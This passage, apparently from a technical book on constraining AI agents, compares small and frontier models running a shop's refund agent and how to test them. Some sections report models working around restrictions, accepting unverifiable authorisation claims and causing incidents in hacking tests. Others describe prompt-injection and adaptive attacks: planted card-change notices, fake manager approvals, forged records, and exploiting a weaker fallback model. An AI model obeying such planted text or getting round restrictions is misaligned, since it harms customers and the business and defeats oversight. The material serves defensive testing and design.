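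Properties that hold by construction still depend on assumptions. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no errors if its record is complete and its rules capture the policy exactly. In their main test, the record was complete, but Sentinel still missed 37 violations, many because its rules did not cover every case.

For a count, some simple mathematics shows how much a zero is worth. If every attack has the same chance ε of success, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − ε)^*n*. The largest ε for which this still happens 5 percent of the time is

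$$\varepsilon_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If all 50 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6 percent. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000 attacks, all of which fail.

For CapLite's zero in 13,935 runs, the formula gives about 0.02 percent. But the runs were not independent. They consisted of the same 929 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, repeated with 15 models, and the pairs drew on only 97 user tasks. The bound changes a great deal with what counts as a separate trial:

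| Unit treated as independent | Number | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 13,935 | 0.02% |
| Pair of user task and attacker's goal | 929 | 0.3% |
| User task | 97 | 3% |

These figures cover only the attacks that were tested. All 13,935 runs used the same planted text, so by themselves they provide very little evidence about other wordings. CapLite's code never interprets the text, which is a better reason to trust it against other wordings.

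An agent can also score zero by doing nothing. CapLite's agents made at least one write in 24.4 percent of the attacked runs, or about 3,400. Counting only those runs raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.09 percent. Anyone who publishes a zero should also publish how many writes and tasks the agents completed.

Finally, the tester may have missed a failure that occurred. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

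Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but a small one. A search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like. And "none as severe" did not rule out milder cases, such as the police tip, which Anthropic reported a month later.

Testers can avoid several of these problems when a constraint is in code. Such a constraint should hold whatever the model outputs, so a tester can replace the model with a program that outputs forbidden calls directly. The program could send the monitor thousands of refunds with wrong cards, wrong amounts and missing confirmations, plus correct ones to check that they still go through. Zhan and colleagues did something similar with the 682 program-generated violations in their smart-home test. In the fixed refund workflow,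 a tester can try all 16 possible outputs and so doesn't need statistics.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A benchmark usually repeats the same attacks against every defence, while a real attacker who fails will try something else. Adaptive testing imitates this by giving the tester knowledge of the defence and many attempts to get past it. In these tests, filters, guard models and warnings in prompts have generally stopped far fewer attacks than their original tests suggested. These defences depend on how a model reads some text, which an attacker can keep rewriting. Even DRIFT, which also restricts the agent's plan, let through more than twice as many attacks when Ma and colleagues used feedback to rewrite them.

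Rewording doesn't help against code that compares two card numbers, so an attacker has to attack whatever the code relies on. For example, planted records got past the looser version of CapLite, and a helper script got around a check in Mingbird.

For the refund agent, testers should therefore know the rules and try to change the records the rules depend on. They could open an account in another customer's name, forge a sender address, add a second card to an order shortly before asking for a refund, or split one large claim into ten small ones. They should see the same refusals a real customer would see and record how many attempts each success took. A weakness that takes 500 attempts to find may not matter for an agent that sorts e-mails into folders. It matters for the refund agent if each success pays 54 dollars and each attempt costs the attacker a tenth of a cent, because 500 attempts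 then cost only 50 cents.

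## Small constrained models compared with frontier models

For the shop, a small model saves a few cents on each refund, but one wrong refund for the steel bottle costs 54 dollars. Constraints in code prevent many of the errors that would make a small model too risky, but a frontier model can run under the same constraints. For refunds of this size, the frontier model is probably worth its price. The small model is best suited to tasks where a mistake costs a few dollars at most, or where a person can undo it.

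### Four designs for the returns mailbox

Suppose the shop uses constraints from earlier chapters. Code takes the card from the order, checks that the order belongs to the customer and is within the refund deadline, waits for the customer to click a confirmation button, and stops paying when refunds reach the day's cap. The shop could put either a small model or a frontier model under these constraints. It could also give a frontier model the written rules in its prompt and little else. Or a constrained small model could pass the e-mails it can't handle to a constrained frontier model. The table shows what would probably happen to five e-mails under each setup.

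| E-mail | Small, constrained | Frontier, few constraints | Frontier, constrained | Small, handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaking bottle | Refunds it | Refunds it | Refunds it | Refunds it cheaply |
| A return, an exchange and a new address | Often fails | Usually manages | Usually manages | Hands it over |
| Planted notice naming card 9902 | Code uses the original card | Usually ignores the notice | Code uses the original card | Code uses the original card |
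| "Your manager approved a late refund" | Code refuses | May pay | Code refuses | Code refuses |
| False claim of a leak | Pays | Usually pays | Usually pays | Pays |

The choice of model matters most for the e-mail with three requests, while the constraints matter most for the planted notice and the invented approval. Nothing in the table helps much with the false leak, because no model can inspect the bottle.

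### The same constraints around different models

Fokou tested the constraints in PARALLAX without an agent model by sending tool calls directly to them, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The default settings blocked 98.9 percent of 280 attacks with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked them all. Replacing the agent's model therefore wouldn't change these results, but replacing the checker might, because fixed rules decide most cases while a classifier and a language model judge some of the harder ones.

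Such a test can't show how much work the agent completes. Reddy and colleagues come closer to a full comparison because they applied their four airline checks to both a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, and a frontier model, GPT-5.2. The checks helped both models, but GPT-4o mini with the checks still performed much worse than GPT-5.2 without them.

However, GPT-4o mini is from 2024, and newer small models may do much better. The LeanGuard tests used newer small models but no frontier model, so the shop would have to run its own test to learn how far a current 4-billion-parameter model falls behind a frontier model under the same rules.

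A model's resistance to attacks still matters if a constraint sometimes fails. Let *m* be the share of attacks that make the model propose the forbidden call, and *c* the share of those calls that the constraint lets through. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{harm})=m\times c$$

If the constraint lets 1 percent of forbidden calls through, 0.4 percent of attacks succeed against a model that obeys 40 percent of them, and 0.001 percent succeed against a model that obeys 0.1 percent. When code always takes the card from the order, no attack on the card gets through, so a more resistant model adds no protection against those attacks. But a guard model makes errors, and a more resistant agent behind it reduces their effect.

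Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but the company's safeguards closed the gap in practice.

### How well frontier models resist planted instructions

Companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models.

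Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 1.0 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. For agents like the shop's, which call tools instead of operating a screen, Fable 5.1's figure was 0.0 percent with 15 attempts.

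Attacks that adapt to their target work better. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker called Shade on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and gives it 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, Anthropic used 110 simulated environments and attacks developed against Opus 4.7. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models with step-by-step reasoning on.

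| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87 | 90.93 | 19.47 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80 | 18.21 | 15.76 |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| Web browsing | 2.64 | 2.09 | 0.28 |
| Web browsing, with auto mode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probes check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The best results therefore come from a frontier model inside a harness that limits it, much like the designs that earlier chapters tested on small models. Although the measured rate for browsing was zero, the true rate could be almost 3 percent if each of the 110 environments counts as one independent trial.

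Sonnet 5, from a less capable tier than Opus 5, was harder to hijack in coding and browsing but easier to hijack when operating a screen. As with the open models, a more capable model isn't always more resistant.

The environment can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the figure reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

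### Why the tests of small and large models don't match

These figures are not comparable with those from the CapLite study, where 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded against the undefended Gemma-4-E2B. That study mainly used one fixed text, and none of its small models faced an attacker trained on the test scenarios. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports training a model to find new attacks because the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning that the tests could no longer reveal much difference between them.

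Results also depend on what the tester counts. With probes on, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.05 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding, and it found at least one working attack in 18 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more for a shop that lets strangers send any number of e-mails.

The frontier results also describe a hosted service rather than a bare model. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a request that might involve hacking, the service can send it to Opus 4.8, an older model. In the stronger Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of the requests, and all the successful attacks came through it. None came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those requests may have contained weaker attacks.

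Attack success rates for a constrained small model and a frontier model are comparable only if both models face the same attacker, tasks and number of attempts. For the refund agent, the shop could give both models the same thousand malicious e-mails and count how often money goes to the wrong card. If code always sends the refund to the original card, both counts should be zero. The shop should also test attacks on the agent's replies, since the code doesn't protect those.

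### How often frontier models break rules

Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used Fable 5.1. The model worked around a restriction to do what the user had asked in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs). At a rate of exactly 0.01 percent, an agent in the shop that handled 300 refunds a day with three outputs each would do this about once every 11 days. The real rate could be quite different, because refunds are unlike the work Anthropic monitored, and monitoring can miss cases.

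In simulated tests, the same model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models, but it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. That is a weakness in a refund agent, because a dishonest customer can claim that a manager has approved the payment. The constrained designs avoid the problem by checking the deadline in code.

Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, improved on some of these measures and got worse on others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the boundaries it has been given. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in the company's agent tests and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so the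 two changes may have the same cause. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

Anthropic's figure of 0.01 percent isn't comparable with the zero forbidden changes under LeanGuard. The LeanGuard figure covers only the rules in LeanGuard's code, while Anthropic's covers a much wider range of restrictions, including some that no monitor enforced.

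### The case for the frontier model

A frontier model plans better, so it loses less performance under a strict constraint. CaMeL, for instance, reduced task success less for the strongest models than for weaker ones. The refund for one bottle needs little planning, so the shop would gain most from a frontier model on e-mails with several requests.

A frontier model also handles gaps in the rules better than a small model does. In Wu and Gong's office test, general rules in the prompt helped GPT-5.4 avoid most of the hidden violations but hardly helped GPT-5.4 nano. The same ability might lead a frontier model to ask staff about a gift card that a customer has already spent, even without a rule about gift cards.

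Frontier models detect their own errors somewhat more often than small models do, although even the best did only modestly better than chance on the airline tasks. Newer models aren't always better at this. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. A shop shouldn't rely on any model to warn it before making a mistake.

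### The case for the small model

Less capable models are generally worse at finding ways around a limit, which helps most when the limits are imperfect. The same lack of ability also makes small models fail at legitimate work.

A small model can also run on the shop's own computer, so customers' letters and order records don't have to leave the building. The shop decides when to change a model it runs itself, while the provider of a hosted frontier model can change which model answers a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. Refund e-mails should rarely trigger safeguards against hacking or biological weapons, but the shop can't rule it out, and its tests of one model are weak evidence of how another will behave.

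Retraining a small model also takes only a few GPU-hours (a few hours on one specialised processor), according to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, so a shop could correct a recurring error overnight. The paper also recommends recording an agent's model calls and using them to train a small replacement. The shop could start with a frontier model, collect records of several thousand refunds that staff have checked, and train a small model on the routine part of the job. It would need to remove private details from the records first, and repeat its safety tests afterwards, because even harmless training can make an agent more willing to do harm.

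Switching models is easier when the rules are separate from the model. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu et al.) proposes an adapter between the two, so that a developer can replace the model without changing the rules. The paper argues for this design without measuring it, but the LeanGuard team ran five models under one set of rules.

### Testing the ten- to thirty-fold saving

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5 had cost 10 and 50 dollars in June. A refund that used a total of 7,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens over three model calls would cost 8 cents with Fable 5.2, with 6 cents for input and 2 cents for output.

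A model on the shop's own laptop has no price per token. Suppose the laptop costs 1,500 dollars, lasts three years and draws 60 watts, each refund takes it a minute, and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity then comes to only 0.03 cents per refund. The laptop adds 1.4 cents at 100 refunds a day, or 0.14 cents at 1,000 a day. The small model would be about 6 times cheaper than Fable 5.2 at the lower volume and almost 50 times cheaper at the higher one. (For a small model rented from a host, a ten- to thirty-fold saving would mean paying 27 to 80 cents per million input tokens.)

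NVIDIA's claimed saving of 10 to 30 times is in delay, energy and computation for a 7-billion-parameter model compared with models 10 to 25 times larger, so much of the saving follows directly from size. It doesn't include the price a provider charges or the work of making a small model reliable enough to use.

To include that work, take a saving of 20 times as the starting point, which puts the small model at 0.4 cents per refund. Assume that the small model needs three votes per step instead of one, and that the harness has to repeat one run in five. For both models, staff spend 20 seconds checking one refund in 20, at 18 dollars an hour, and the shop spends 800 dollars on writing and reviewing rules, spread over 50,000 refunds. The costs per refund, in cents, are:

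| Item | Small, constrained | Frontier, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| Extra votes | 0.80 | 0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.24 | 0 |
| Checks by staff | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Writing the rules | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| **Total** | **3.54** | **10.10** |

The saving falls from 20 times to just under 3 times, or about 2,400 dollars a year at 100 refunds a day. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. A heavy defence would reduce the saving further (CaMeL more than tripled the tokens that small agents used), and human review would reduce it even more. Checking each refund would cost 10 cents, more than the frontier model itself, so a small model that needs constant checking saves the shop nothing if the frontier model doesn't need it.

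Frontier prices are also falling. Fable's price dropped by a fifth in five months, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work while costing 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Small models are improving too, so the ratio may not shrink, but each time the frontier price halves, so do the cents the shop can save.

### Handing over the hard cases

NVIDIA's paper recommends using small models by default and calling a large one only when necessary. In the shop, this could work as follows:

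1. The small model reads the e-mail and proposes a refund, which the harness holds.
2. Code looks for signs of trouble, such as a refusal by the monitor, disagreement between votes, more than one request in the e-mail or an unusually large amount.
3. If it finds none, it pays the refund.
4. Otherwise, it sends the original e-mail and the order records to the frontier model. It leaves out the small model's own summary, which might repeat a planted instruction as if it came from the shop.
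5. The frontier model's proposal goes through the same monitor, and anything still unresolved goes to staff.

The handover must come before the first write call, because a better model can't recover money that has already gone to the wrong person.

The saving depends on how many cases the harness passes to the frontier model. If the frontier model costs 20 times as much as the small model and receives 30 percent of the e-mails, the average cost per e-mail is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 times that of the small model, or about a third of the cost of using the frontier model for everything. Even if the small model were free, the system would still cost 30 percent as much as using the frontier model for everything.

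Safety depends on which cases the small model hands over. Suppose it gets 5 percent of refunds wrong. Handing over a random 30 percent of refunds leaves 3.5 percent wrong. If the 30 percent are instead chosen by signs of trouble, and include four in five of the errors, only 1 percent are left wrong.

That target is demanding. For three of the four models Mehta tested, handing over every question on which an agent's runs disagreed would have kept wrong answers to about 7 percent of the total. Those questions were harder than sorting a complaint into one of five categories, but the shop should still have code check everything it can and use disagreement between runs only for the rest.

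Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 illustrates a risk of mixing models, which is that an attacker can exploit the weaker one. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, success rates were almost equal, at 0.07 percent for Fable 5.1 and 0.06 percent for the fallback. Only Shade, the trained attacker, exposed the weaker model, though its training on earlier Claude models may have given it an advantage against Opus 4.8. The shop sends requests in the opposite direction, from a weaker model to a stronger one, but an attacker could still write a simple e-mail that stays with the small model. The constraints around that model therefore have to be strong enough on their own. The attacker could also send complicated e-mails to run up the bill. Ten thousand would cost 800 dollars at 8 cents each, unless the shop limited how many one sender could submit.

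### When the cheaper agent costs more

The price of a run is only part of what an agent costs. Let *c*ₛ be the cost of the small model, *h* the share of cases it hands over, *c*_f the cost of the frontier model, *u* the share of cases that end in an undetected failure, and *H* the harm that each of those causes. The expected cost per case is

$$C=c_s+h\,c_f+u\,H$$

The shop pays for the small model every time, for the frontier model some of the time, and for the mistakes that nobody catches. If it uses only the frontier model, the cost is *c*_f + *uH*, where *u* is now the frontier model's failure rate.

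In this example, the small model costs 1, the frontier model costs 20, and the small model hands over 30 percent of cases. The example uses invented failure rates, with 1 percent of cases ending in an undetected failure under this design and 0.2 percent with the frontier model alone.

| Harm per undetected failure | Small model with handover | Frontier model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 + 6 + 10 = 17 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
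| 5,000 | 1 + 6 + 50 = 57 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

The small model with handover costs less than the other design when an undetected failure does 1,000 units of harm, but almost twice as much when it does 5,000. If *H* is the harm from an undetected failure, the two designs cost the same when 7 + 0.01*H* = 20 + 0.002*H*, which gives *H* = 1,625.

At the prices above, one unit is 0.4 cents, so the designs break even at a harm of $6.50. A wrong refund for the steel bottle costs $54.04, or 13,510 units. At that level of harm, the expected cost per refund is about 57 cents with handover and 19 cents with the frontier model alone.

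The small model could still be the better choice if constraints brought the two failure rates closer. For the 54-dollar bottle, the rates would have to differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. That might be possible in the fixed refund workflow, which leaves the model little to decide. Failures common to both models don't affect the choice. If a customer lies about a leak and both models would approve the refund, the shop loses 54 dollars with either one.

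The same formula supports constraining the frontier model too. In the example above, writing the rules costs 1.6 cents per refund, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one wrong 54-dollar refund for about every 3,400 refunds handled. Running a check in code costs almost nothing compared with an 8-cent model call.

### Which work suits which design

A small model under constraints suits frequent, repetitive work with few possible actions, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. Examples include sorting complaints, filing documents and looking up the status of an order. It may also be the only acceptable choice when data can't leave the organization's premises, and difficult cases should then go to staff.

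A frontier model with few constraints makes sense for varied work that nobody can plan in advance, as long as the model can't do lasting damage. For example, it could explore a new dataset, or write a program in a virtual machine that the user can delete. The virtual machine is still a constraint, and the user should review the results before they go anywhere else.

When the work is varied and mistakes are expensive, the frontier model should run under the same constraints as a small one. Examples include agents that pay new suppliers, handle large refunds or negotiate exchanges. A monitor can check the amount and the recipient, but unusual requests still have to be understood.

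Handing cases over to a frontier model works best when most cases are routine and code can identify the hard ones before any money is paid out. The refund amount is a particularly good signal because the harness has the exact figure and nothing written in an e-mail can hide it. With the invented failure rates above, the shop could let the small model handle the refund for a 4-dollar replacement lid and send the one for the 54-dollar bottle to the frontier model.
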